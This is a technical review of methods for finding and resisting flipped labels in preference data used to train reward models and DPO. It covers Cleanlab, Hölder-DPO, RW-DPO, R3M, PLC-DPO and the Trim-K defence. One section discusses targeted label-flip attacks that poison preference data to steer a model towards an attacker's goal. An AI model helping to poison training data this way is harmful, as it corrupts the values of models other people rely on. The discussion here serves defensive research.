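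Confident learning is stricter than counting every negative margin, which Wang and colleagues did with their ten reward models, and it uses predictions for labels the model hasn't trained on. If every annotator would intend the same answer on each pair and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the exact-recovery theorem applies. A perfect model then gives the better response a probability of 0.9, the threshold t is 0.82, and confident learning finds exactly the flipped labels.

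### A perfect model flags correct labels

Now take data with no flips, in which every pair has a true margin of 1, so that the worse response wins 27% of the time by chance. A perfect reward model gives the better response a probability of 0.73 on every pair. Its average confidence in the recorded labels is

t = 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.61.

For each label that favours the worse response, the opposite label has a probability of 0.73, which is above the threshold. Confident learning therefore flags 27% of the labels and estimates an error rate of 27%. All of these flags are false positives, because every annotator recorded the answer they intended.

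These pairs violate the theorem's condition on the predicted probabilities. If the true label is the answer the annotator meant to give, the ideal probability of that answer without flips is 1. On a pair where the annotator meant to choose the worse response, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.27, below the 0.61 threshold it should meet. A better model would not help. The theory requires the true label to determine the ideal prediction, but a model predicts from the prompt and responses, and on a hard pair the same text can come with either true label.

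We could instead define the true label as the one that favors the better response. Then the data look exactly like unanimous pairs with 27% of labels flipped, and the theorem holds. Confident learning correctly finds the labels that oppose the better response, but none of them was flipped. If margins differ between pairs, the theorem no longer applies even under this definition, because the error probability depends on the pair, while the theory allows it to depend only on the true label.

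Mixing close and clear pairs also makes the output unstable. In the next table, the model is perfect, the flip rate is always 10%, and only the share of pairs with a margin of 1 changes. The rest have a margin of 5.

| Pairs with a margin of 1 | Threshold t | Labels flagged | Detection rate | Precision | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57 | 32% | 73% | 23% | 32% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 23% | 84% | 36% | 23% |
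| 40% | 0.71 | 6% | 60% | 94% | 11% |
| 0% | 0.81 | 11% | 99% | 94% | 11% |

With these flips, the model gives the better response a probability of 0.685 on the close pairs. The method flags every opposing label on those pairs if the threshold is below 0.685 and none if it is above. Reducing the share of close pairs from 60% to 40% raises the threshold above that value and cuts the estimated flip rate from 23% to 11%, though the actual rate hasn't changed. Real margins vary continuously, so the estimate would change more gradually, but it would still depend on the share of close pairs.

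When a dataset has mostly clear pairs, as in the lower half of the table, the flags are reliable and the estimated error rate is only slightly too high. But developers can't tell from the estimate alone which half of the table applies to their dataset.

### Cleanlab's figures for five datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. Their estimated noise rate is the share of items that Cleanlab flagged.

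| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Helpful-harmless | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People (Reddit users) | 355,456 | 47.8% |

They describe the range as running up to "severe corruption nearing 50%". If the top two figures were rates of random flips, they would contradict other evidence. The accuracy of Yeh and colleagues' DPO model implies that at most 28% of the helpful-harmless labels can be random flips. For SHP, a flip rate of 47.8% would limit any model's accuracy to about 52%, but *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl*, a preference model trained on SHP and the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, has a stated accuracy of 72.8%.

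Pan and colleagues most likely split each helpful-harmless pair into two items, labelling one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The usual training set has 160,800 pairs, and their count of 321,600 items is exactly twice that. Listing each pair in both orders would also double the count, but they define an item as a prompt with a single response and a score. They don't explain how they prepared this dataset or SHP. SHP's item count doesn't show whether they split pairs, because it is close to the number of training pairs (348,718), not double.

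The three datasets with low figures have ratings for individual responses. Pan and colleagues used the helpfulness score in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, and divided each into high and low. They then used Cleanlab to find responses whose rating didn't fit their text. This is a sensible way to look for wrong ratings, but a wrong rating is not a flipped preference, so the low figures don't show that few preferences are flipped.

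### Why "chosen" is not a property of one response

In a preference pair, "chosen" means only that a response beat the other one in the pair. The "chosen" response in the helpful-harmless pair about burgling a neighbour's house is harmful, as is the one it beat, and the "rejected" suggestions in the pair about San Diego are as reasonable as the "chosen" ones. SHP's labels are also relative. According to Stanford, which published the dataset, each item compares two comments under the same Reddit post, and one counts as preferred if it has the higher score despite being written later. If comment A beats B and B beats C, then B is "rejected" in one pair and "chosen" in the other, so a classifier that reads B alone can't predict both labels.

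Confident learning will flag many such labels even if they are all correct. Suppose the two responses in each pair have rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, the one with the higher reward is always chosen, and a classifier predicts from the exact rewards. The probability that a response is "chosen" is then its reward percentile, u. Among chosen responses, u averages 2/3, so the threshold for "chosen" is 2/3, and by symmetry so is the threshold for "rejected". The method therefore flags chosen responses with u below 1/3, since their probability of "rejected" is above 2/3. These are poor responses that were paired with a worse one, and they make up (1/3)² = 1/9 of chosen responses. It also flags 1/9 of rejected responses, which are good ones that were paired with a better one. In total, it flags 11% of the items and estimates an error rate of 17%.

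The flagged share grows as the classifier gets worse at predicting the labels. If its probabilities are all close to one half and unrelated to the labels, both thresholds are also about one half, and the method flags about half of the items. Such a classifier therefore flags nearly the same share as Cleanlab's 47.8% for SHP, whatever the flip rate.

The same reasoning limits how accurate the classifiers behind the top two figures could have been. If both thresholds were at least one half, the classifiers got every flagged item wrong, so their accuracy was at most 61% on the helpful-harmless data and 52% on SHP.

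Such low accuracy is plausible for single responses. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained simple linear classifiers on language models' internal activations, using 500 labelled pairs. When the classifiers compared both responses, they picked the recorded winner in 57 to 62% of the helpful-harmless pairs. A classifier given only one response has less information, so its accuracy is likely to be lower. In plots of the activations, chosen and rejected responses formed two mostly overlapping clusters with different centres.

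Splitting the pairs can also cause classification errors during cross-validation. The two responses in a pair often follow the same long conversation, so the classifier's inputs are nearly identical, but their labels are always opposite. If only one is in the training data, a classifier that memorises it will tend to give the other the same label, which is wrong. Keeping both responses in the same fold would avoid this.

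The 39% is therefore best read as a measure of how hard it is to guess, without seeing the rival response, whether a response from the helpful-harmless data won its comparison. Flipped labels add to the figure, but so do close pairs, good responses that lost to better ones, bad responses that beat worse ones, and a weak classifier. Converting the figure into a flip rate would require knowing how much each contributes. Running Cleanlab on whole pairs would supply the missing rival, but close pairs would still be a problem.

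### A filter that leaves costly labels unmatched

Pan and colleagues use the Cleanlab estimate to set how much data their own method, SelectiveRM, ignores. It builds on optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two collections. One collection contains the responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching recorded item i with prediction j is

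‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z is a fixed numerical representation of the text, r_i the recorded label, r̂_j the prediction and ℓ the loss between them. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport matches everything, including wrong labels. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a share κ of the total and leaves out the part that matches worst. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the Cleanlab estimate. At each training step, the method computes new predictions, solves the matching problem and updates the reward model only on the matched items, so an item left out at one step can return later.

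They tested it on the three datasets with ratings, after flipping 20% of the training labels. The table shows the mean squared error on unaltered test labels, where lower is better.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

It also did better than the other 14 methods Pan and colleagues tried, and it worked best when κ was close to the share of labels they had not flipped. Cleanlab is a reasonable guide to that share in these datasets, because it flagged few labels before they flipped any. On the helpful-harmless data, setting κ by the same rule would leave out 39% of the items at every step, and most of those items may have correct labels. Pan and colleagues did not train on that dataset or on SHP.

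The theorem covers only the items that the method keeps. It bounds the model's loss against the true labels on those items by the matching cost plus a term for the remaining wrong labels. The argument that this last term is small is informal and relies on wrong labels having a high matching cost because they disagree with the labels of similar texts. The theory also assumes that similar texts have similar true scores. This assumption suits ratings, but it fails for pairs split into "chosen" and "rejected" responses whenever two nearly identical responses get opposite labels.

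## Hölder-DPO: a loss that discounts strongly contradicted labels

Hölder-DPO gives a label less weight the more strongly the model contradicts it. It does this during training, whereas confident learning looks for suspect labels afterwards. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) bases the method on robust statistics, which studies estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. The paper then uses the trained model to estimate the flip rate and to rank pairs by how suspect their labels are.

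### How far a flipped label moves the model

If one of ten numbers grows without limit, their average does too, but their median does not. The influence function measures this sensitivity as how fast an estimate changes when a small share of bad data is added. An estimator is redescending if the influence of a bad value falls back to zero as the value becomes more extreme.

For preference data, the estimate is the trained parameters and the bad data are the flipped labels. Fujisawa and colleagues show that the influence of flipped labels depends on their training gradient, computed at the parameters that clean labels would give. Let g be the model's margin for the labelled winner. A flipped label on a very clear pair has a very negative g, so a loss is redescending if a label's weight approaches zero as g becomes more negative.

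DPO fails this test because its weight, σ(−g), approaches 1 as the model contradicts a label more strongly. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the weight approaches 0.80 for conservative DPO and 1.33 for rDPO, the unbiased correction. All three weights are bounded, which limits the influence of any one label, but strongly contradicted labels continue to affect training.

The paper's proof that Dr. DPO also fails is wrong. Dr. DPO multiplies the DPO weight by σ(g)^(1/β′), where β′ is a setting, and divides by the average of that factor over the dataset. When few labels are flipped, the clean pairs keep this average well above zero, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label approaches zero. The proof averages over only the flipped pairs, although the paper's own formula for the Dr. DPO gradient uses the whole dataset. The average over flipped pairs shrinks along with the factor, so these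 pairs appear to keep their weight.

The forward correction and the sigmoid loss are also redescending, with weights of 0.01 and 0.002 at a margin of −6. The property is therefore more common than Fujisawa and colleagues suggest by calling Hölder-DPO the first loss to have it.

### The extra factor

DPO training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the recorded labels and the model's predictions. Hölder-DPO uses a different divergence with a setting γ, and γ = 0 gives DPO back. In the influence function, the change multiplies the DPO weight by σ(g)^γ, the model's probability for the recorded label raised to the power γ. These are the weights at the default, γ = 2:

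| Margin g | DPO weight | Extra factor σ(g)² | Weight in the theorem | Weight in the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.00004 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.012 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.23 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.043 | 0.012 |

At a margin of 3, DPO gives a flipped label about twenty times the weight of a correct one, and in the theorem Hölder-DPO reverses that ratio.

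The last column differs because the exact loss contains an integral over all possible data, which nobody can compute. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the training pairs, an approximation they describe as coarse. The loss for each pair becomes

ℓ(g) = −(1 + γ) σ(g)^γ + γ σ(g)^(1+γ),

and its weight is γ(1 + γ) σ(g)^γ σ(−g)². This still fades to zero, so the training loss is redescending as well. But at γ = 2 the weight is the same at −3 and +3, and ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals −1 at every margin. The default version of Hölder-DPO is therefore a symmetric loss, like the sigmoid loss in SymPO.

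That is a second reason to expect Hölder-DPO to withstand random flips. It also means that, as with SymPO, even a weak preference can push the margin towards infinity.

### Estimating the flip rate without clean data

The method estimates the flip rate and flags labels in five steps:

1. Train with Hölder-DPO and compute s = σ(g) for every pair. This is the model's probability for the recorded label.
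2. Assume that the flipped labels had no effect on training. The model then describes only the clean labels, which make up a share 1 − ε of the data. Multiply its predictions by a scale ξ and choose the ξ that best fits all the data. It should come out near 1 − ε.
3. Use the known solution for the best ξ, which is the average of s^γ over the data divided by the integral of s^(1+γ) over all possible data.
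4. Replace the integral with the average of s^(1+γ) over the dataset. Because s is below 1, this makes the ratio larger than 1, which would mean a negative flip rate. To bring it back into range, multiply by the average of s. The estimated flip rate is then 1 − mean(s) × mean(s^γ) / mean(s^(1+γ)).
5. Sort the pairs by s and flag the lowest ones, up to the estimated share.

The adjustment in step 4 is exact if the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. Otherwise, the formula measures how much the model's confidence varies from pair to pair. At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, so every s is 0.5 and the estimate is zero regardless of the actual flip rate. The estimate can therefore be too low because training has not yet separated the pairs.

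### Flipped labels have to be in the tail

Step 2 depends on what Fujisawa and colleagues call tail contamination. They assume that some parameter setting reproduces the clean preferences exactly, and that this ideal model gives flipped labels so little probability that the average of s^γ over those labels is close to zero.

Whether that is true depends on the margin. The next table shows the case where the model has learned the Bradley-Terry probabilities perfectly, every pair has the same true margin, and γ is 2.

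| True margin | Average s², unflipped labels | Average s², flipped labels | Estimate with no flips | Estimate with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.045 | 4.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 14% | 17% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

The assumption is reasonable at a margin of 5. At a margin of 1, flipped labels score about half as high as unflipped ones, and at a margin of zero the two are indistinguishable. When the assumption fails, the exact formula in step 3 gives too low an estimate, about 5% instead of 10% at a margin of 1. The practical formula in step 4 gives too high an estimate, because honest choices of the worse response also make s vary. It gives 14% when there are no flips, and adding 10% flips raises the estimate by only three points.

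Training at γ = 2 can make this worse. If the symmetric loss pushes every margin whose true value is 1 towards infinity, s approaches 1 for labels that favour the better response and 0 for the rest. The estimate then approaches the share of labels that favour the worse response, which is 27% with no flips and 32% with 10% flips.

The ranking in step 5 has the same limitation. If an annotator honestly prefers the worse response in a pair, that label receives the same s as a flipped label favouring the same response, so the method flags both or neither. Fujisawa and colleagues say in an appendix that they treat the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise to filter out. They consider this reasonable for reducing toxicity or following instructions, but inappropriate where minority views matter.

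*PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct suspect labels, makes the related criticism that earlier robust methods, including rDPO and Dr. DPO, do not adequately account for pairs that carry no information about preferences. Hölder-DPO also has no separate category for such pairs, since it models the data as a mixture of clean and flipped labels.

### Detection tests with added flips

Fujisawa and colleagues tested detection on the film-review task that Chowdhury and colleagues used for rDPO. They dropped every pair whose sentiment scores differed by 0.1 or less. These are the pairs on which the tail assumption is least plausible. They then flipped 10 to 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs.

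The estimated flip rate was accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped, then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the estimate depended heavily on γ. The detection and false-flag rates below are calculated from the published estimates and precision.

| γ | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 3% |
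| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 6% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 11% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 16% |

Random flagging would have a precision of 40%, so the ranking contains a lot of information about which labels are flipped. The estimated flip rate is less useful, because a developer who did not know the true rate would get anything from 24% to 44% on the same data, depending on γ, and could not tell from the labels that γ = 6 comes closest. Precision is high at γ = 2 partly because the method underestimates the flip rate, so it flags only the most suspect labels and misses almost half of the flips.

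The results were close to perfect on HH_Golden, the variant of the helpful-harmless data with very clear preferences. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer in each of its 42,500 training pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels, then trained models of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. This test is about as favourable to the method as it could be, because a model that learns to recognise GPT-4's writing can find nearly every flip without judging which answer is more helpful.

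They also trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of labels flipped. The 8-billion-parameter model won 63.1% of comparisons with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. This is evidence that training still works despite the flipped labels, but the experiment did not measure how well the method detects them.

### A quarter of Anthropic's dataset

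On the helpful-harmless data with no added flips, Hölder-DPO estimated a flip rate of about 25%, the highest of three datasets. Fujisawa and colleagues say this agrees with earlier reports of noise, but the earlier figures mostly measure disagreement, and this one largely does too. Hölder-DPO would estimate a flip rate of 14 to 27% even on a dataset with no flips and a margin of 1 on every pair, depending on how much training had increased the margins.

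A true rate of 25% would also exceed the 22.5% upper limit on random flips. That limit follows from the accuracy of Yeh and colleagues' DPO model if either label is equally likely for a fifth of the pairs.

The labels on the two flagged pairs that the paper prints also look more deliberate than accidental. One user asks how to snort cocaine, and the other asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses in each pair help the user, and the label favours the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the other response is more helpful. But an annotator judging harmlessness should prefer the response that helps less with spying on someone, so the annotators may have intended these labels.

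Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every training method tested, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full data. The paper shows the gains in a chart but gives no figures. The improvement is useful to a developer, but it doesn't confirm that the removed labels were flipped, because pairs with two harmful responses could hold back training even if they were labeled correctly. A comparison with removing a random quarter of the pairs, or the quarter with the smallest margins, would have helped separate these explanations.

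### Removing the pairs where a flip would do most damage

An attacker can choose to flip labels that do not end up in the tail. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes Trim-K, a defence that does not try to identify which labels are flipped.

The theory, like the error bound for rDPO, covers log-linear models. Let v be the difference between the two responses' fixed feature vectors. Reversing the label changes the pair's gradient by βv, whatever the model's current parameters. The length of βv, called the pair's impact, can therefore be computed before training and doesn't depend on which response is labeled as preferred. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest impact and trains on the remaining N − K.

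Let T be the total impact of the K removed pairs and δ the highest impact among those that remain. For any set of at most K flips, the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

(Kδ + T)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term is the harm from discarding pairs, most of which may have correct labels, and the second is the harm from flipped labels that remain. If training also stays within a bounded region where the loss has enough curvature, Yang, Xu and Lai use this to bound how far the trained model can end up from the clean one, however long training lasts.

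The guarantee covers both hostile flips and hard pairs, but it is weak. Ordinary DPO on the attacked data has a gradient error of at most T/N, and T/N is never larger than the bound for Trim-K. A tighter version of the theorem replaces the first term with the actual error from trimming, which can be much smaller, but calculating that error requires the clean labels.

In their main experiment, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from SHP, the Reddit dataset, and set K to the exact number of flips. The table shows the KL divergence between the model trained on clean labels and each defended model, so lower is better. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

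| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. It does slightly worse than DPO against the targeted attack, which picks flips that together push the model towards a chosen goal. Most of the improvement against this attack comes from the penalty. rDPO is by far the best method against random flips, which it was designed for, but the worst against the targeted attack.

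Yang, Xu and Lai point out that once a model has fitted the attacker's labels, the clean labels that contradict them have high loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight. Redescending losses such as Hölder-DPO could fail in the same way, though they did not test Hölder-DPO.

Trim-K detects random flips no better than chance. With 30% of labels flipped, its precision and detection rate are both about 30%. Under the targeted attack, it removed 42% of the flipped pairs.

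We can't infer the number of flips from the chosen K either. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, Yang, Xu and Lai chose K by comparing the trained models with a clean one on held-out pairs. In 21 of 36 cases, the chosen K was below the actual number of flips, so the guarantee would not hold.

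## Reliability-weighted DPO and the limit on detecting a flip from one label

Trim-K is not designed to identify which labels are flipped. Luo and colleagues worked out how well any method could identify them from one label per pair. They use the two-step model, in which a Bradley-Terry choice is followed by a possible flip.

Suppose we know a pair's true margin d exactly, and the label is as likely to be flipped as not. An unflipped label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one opposes it with the same probability. The best rule is therefore to call a label flipped when it opposes the better response. The rule fails when the annotator's original choice was the worse response, whether or not a flip followed. Its error rate is

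1 − σ(|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|).

This is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2, 5% at 3 and 0.7% at 5. A better reward model can't lower these figures, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. New labels from other annotators can't lower them either, since they only improve the estimate of the margin.

### Why finding every flip takes margins of order log n

When the margin |d| is wide, the error rate is close to e^(−|d|), so n pairs with the same margin produce about n × e^(−|d|) errors. That number falls below one only when the margin exceeds log n, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. At that margin, an annotator would choose the worse response about once in 100,000 comparisons, and few real pairs are likely to be that clear.

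Luo and colleagues prove that if every margin exceeds log n by any fixed factor above one, the probability of classifying every label correctly approaches one as the number of pairs, n, grows. They also prove that if a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, however large, that probability goes to zero, at least when flips are as likely as not. For example, with 1,000 pairs at a margin of 5, the best rule classifies all of them correctly only about once in 800 attempts. Collecting more pairs makes the task harder because each one is another chance to make a mistake.

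### What a contradicted label implies at a 10% flip rate

Flips are presumably rarer than one label in two. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a label opposing the better response by a margin d is flipped:

odds = e^d × ε / (1 − ε).

At a flip rate of 10%, the odds of a flip start at 1 to 9, and each unit of margin multiplies them by 2.7. This gives the probabilities of 23%, 45% and 69% reported earlier for margins of 1, 2 and 3. A flip becomes more likely than not only above a break-even margin of log 9, or 2.2. The break-even margin is 2.9 at a flip rate of 5% and 1.4 at 20%.

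Below the break-even margin, every label is more likely to be right than flipped, so flagging nothing produces the fewest errors. On pairs with a margin of 1, this rule is wrong about only 10% of the labels, but those are all the flipped ones, so its detection rate is zero.

Knowing which types of pair tend to have flipped labels changes the prior odds that a given label is flipped. If half the labels on a certain type of pair are flipped, the break-even margin for that type is zero. FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, learns a flip rate from features of the pair, so it can do better than a single 10% rate allows if its model of the flips is right.

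*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Bayes calculation during training. It uses the model's current margin and the annotator's reliability to compute the probability that each label is correct. It then trains on a mixture of the label and its reversal, weighted by that probability, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities over their labels. Repeating these steps is an instance of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables.

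Cao and colleagues prove that the repeated updates recover each annotator's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are exactly right and aren't all one half. Knowing an annotator's flip rate doesn't identify which labels were flipped. If every pair had a margin of 1 and an annotator flipped 10% of labels, the method would recover the 10% from enough labels, but no single label would have more than a 23% chance of being flipped. Assuming the model is exactly right also means assuming the margins are known, and ordinary preference data can't separate them from the flip rate.

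### One weight for each pair

RW-DPO (reliability-weighted DPO), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives every pair its own weight w between 0 and 1. If z is the model's margin for the labelled winner, the recorded label has probability

w σ(z) + (1 − w) σ(−z).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of ½ removes the pair's effect on training, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. Setting every weight to 1 − ε gives the forward correction.

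With one free weight w per label, the model could discard any label it contradicts by setting w to 0. A minimax-concave penalty on −log w discourages this. The penalty is zero at full weight and rises with an initial slope λ as w falls, so a small contradiction isn't enough to lower the weight. The slope then declines, and the penalty stops rising once w is below a "saturation weight". Because the penalty is bounded, the weight of a label that the model strongly contradicts can fall to 0.

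The full procedure alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, keeping every weight at 1.
2. Divide all the margins by a robust measure of their spread. Otherwise the margins would grow as training continued, and a fixed penalty would flag more and more labels.
3. Keep w = 1 for every label that the model agrees with or contradicts by less than a cut c. On the first pass, lower the other weights to (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|)), where z is now the scaled margin.
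4. Retrain the model with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. A reduced weight faces a smaller penalty, so it can fall further, and once it reaches the saturation weight the next update sets it to 0.

With a cut of 1, a label contradicted by 2 units of spread gets a weight of 0.73 on the first pass, and one contradicted by 3 units gets 0.67. The saturation weight determines whether repeated updates later bring such weights to 0. With a saturation weight of 0.3, the updates reverse every label contradicted by more than 1.87 units, while with 0.005 they reverse none.

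The starting point matters because a model with the opposite preferences and weights near 0 fits the labels equally well, which is the same ambiguity as between flip rates of ε and 1 − ε. The penalty favours the solution that reverses fewer labels, and starting from a DPO model steers training towards that solution.

A pair's weight depends only on its margin, so an honest choice of the worse response gets the same weight as a flip on the same pair. The same is true of Hölder-DPO.

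### What the consistency theorems assume

Luo and colleagues prove two theorems about a linear version of RW-DPO, in which each margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. The first shows that, as the number of pairs grows, the learned feature weights converge to the right direction and the average error in the pair weights goes to zero. The second shows that the share of flips missed and the share of correct labels flagged also go to zero. Both hold when a fixed fraction of labels is flipped, even if the flips depend on the features.

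These theorems are compatible with the detection limit because they assume that margins grow faster than log n. With 100,000 pairs, log n is about 11.5, and typical margins would have to be well above that. Annotators would also have to become more decisive as a developer collected more data, but real margins don't change with the size of the dataset. The theorems show that learning the weights and the model together can work when nearly all flips are detectable, but they give no reason to think that this is true of preference data.

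The first DPO model also has to point in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues expect this when flips are random and the features are distributed symmetrically, though they don't prove it for growing margins. Flips that depend on the features can break the assumption even when fewer than half the labels are flipped. Suppose the flipped pairs are exactly the ones where the annotators' real preference conflicts with a rule such as "longer is better". The labels then follow the rule almost perfectly, so DPO learns the rule and RW-DPO stays close to it.

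The theorems have two further limits. They cover a fixed number of passes, and the error bound grows with each pass, so they don't show that repeating the updates improves the direction. They also don't cover the size of the margins, which matters for DPO. Only close pairs carry information about margin size, and on those pairs a flip looks like an ordinary chance result.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover their language-model experiments. Those runs update the weights one batch at a time, after a short period of plain DPO instead of a full first fit. With the cut of 0.85 and saturation weight of 0.005 they used, no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label in the language model and only reduced the influence of the labels it flagged.

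### R3M: shifting the margin instead

Two years earlier, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed a different correction for each pair. Their method, R3M, adds a shift δ to the margin, so that the recorded label has probability σ(z + δ). It charges λ|δ| for the shift, an L1 penalty, whose slope never declines. For a given model, the best shift is

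δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).

With λ = 0.9, R3M shifts only labels with a margin below −2.2, raising the sum of margin and shift to −2.2. This is the same cutoff as in the Bayes calculation for a 10% flip rate. But a shifted label keeps a training weight of λ. At a margin of −6, R3M lowers the weight only from DPO's 1.00 to 0.90, so flipped labels on clear pairs still pull the model the wrong way. A smaller λ would lower that weight but would also shift more labels; at λ = 0.5, R3M shifts every label with a negative margin.

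Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in the rewards and shifts. If s of the n labels have a nonzero true shift, the bound is of order s/n plus a term for ordinary sampling error, so it goes to zero only if s/n does. If s/n stays at 10%, for example, more data doesn't bring the bound below a fixed level.

The proof also sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for δ. At that value every shift is zero, so R3M becomes ordinary reward-model training and flags no labels. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that R3M can identify outliers.

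In practice, Bukharin and colleagues chose other values of λ, and R3M gave nonzero shifts to 1.2% of pairs in the helpful-harmless data and 10.8% in the summarization data. These percentages depend on λ and aren't estimates of the flip rate. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summarization labels may be noisier, but labelers and researchers agreed more often on summaries than on helpful-harmless pairs.

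R3M did help training. Its models beat the starting model on 64.1% of dialogue prompts and 62.1% of summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues also flipped the labels with the widest true margins. These flips should be the easiest to detect, but wide margins help little if the model measuring them has learned from the flips. For one robot, at the lowest level of such flips, R3M reached 90% of the return from training on the true reward, and ordinary training reached 94%. At the highest level, R3M reached 21% and ordinary training 9%.

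### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Both R3M and RW-DPO measure how far the model contradicts a label. PLC-DPO (Posterior Label Correction DPO) adds a third possibility, that the pair has no clear winner. Its formula divides each pair among three states, "clean", "flip" and "tie".

The method scales each pair's margin by subtracting the running average and dividing by the running standard deviation. A high scaled margin z raises the share of the clean state, a low z raises the share of the flip state, and a z near zero favours the tie state. The loss combines ordinary DPO for the clean share, DPO with the label reversed for the flip share, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero for the tie share. The method uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training, then applies the correction more strongly to pairs where one state dominates.

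Subtracting the average can shift most of a pair's weight to the flip state even when the model agrees with the label. Suppose margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A label that the model supports by 0.5 then has a scaled margin of −0.5. If all three states start with equal weight, the default settings assign 70% of this pair to the flip state. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it never reduces the weight of a label that the model supports.

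The state shares are not probabilities from a model of how people label. The PLC-DPO paper cautions against treating them as an audit of the dataset and leaves a theoretical analysis to future work.

### Simulated flips on clear pairs

Luo and colleagues compared flip detection in a linear simulation where only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 could have flipped labels. The margins had a standard deviation of 4, and 5% or 10% of all labels were flipped.

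| Method | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| L1 shifts, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% |

RW-DPO is far more precise than PLC-DPO or the L1 shifts. But trimmed logistic regression, a simpler method that discards the worst-fitting labels, does about as well.

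The precision is high because the test was easy. Flips were limited to pairs with margins of at least 3.5, which are about 38% of all pairs, so a 10% overall flip rate means that about 26% of the labels on those pairs are flipped. By Bayes' rule, a label that contradicts a margin of 3.5 then has a 92% chance of being a flip. When Luo and colleagues allowed flips at margins down to 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate fell to 70% and its precision to 83%.

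With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, RW-DPO can also reverse labels. At these settings, it reversed 56% of the flipped labels on pairs with margins of at least 3.5, and 99% of its reversals were correct.

In a second simulation, flips were random and margins narrower. RW-DPO's estimate of the feature weights had a relative error of 0.381, compared with 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for rDPO, the unbiased loss correction. The forward correction, which doesn't identify individual flips, had an error of 0.385. So most of the improvement in estimation doesn't require detecting individual flips. Every method was tuned on validation pairs with clean labels, which developers often don't have.

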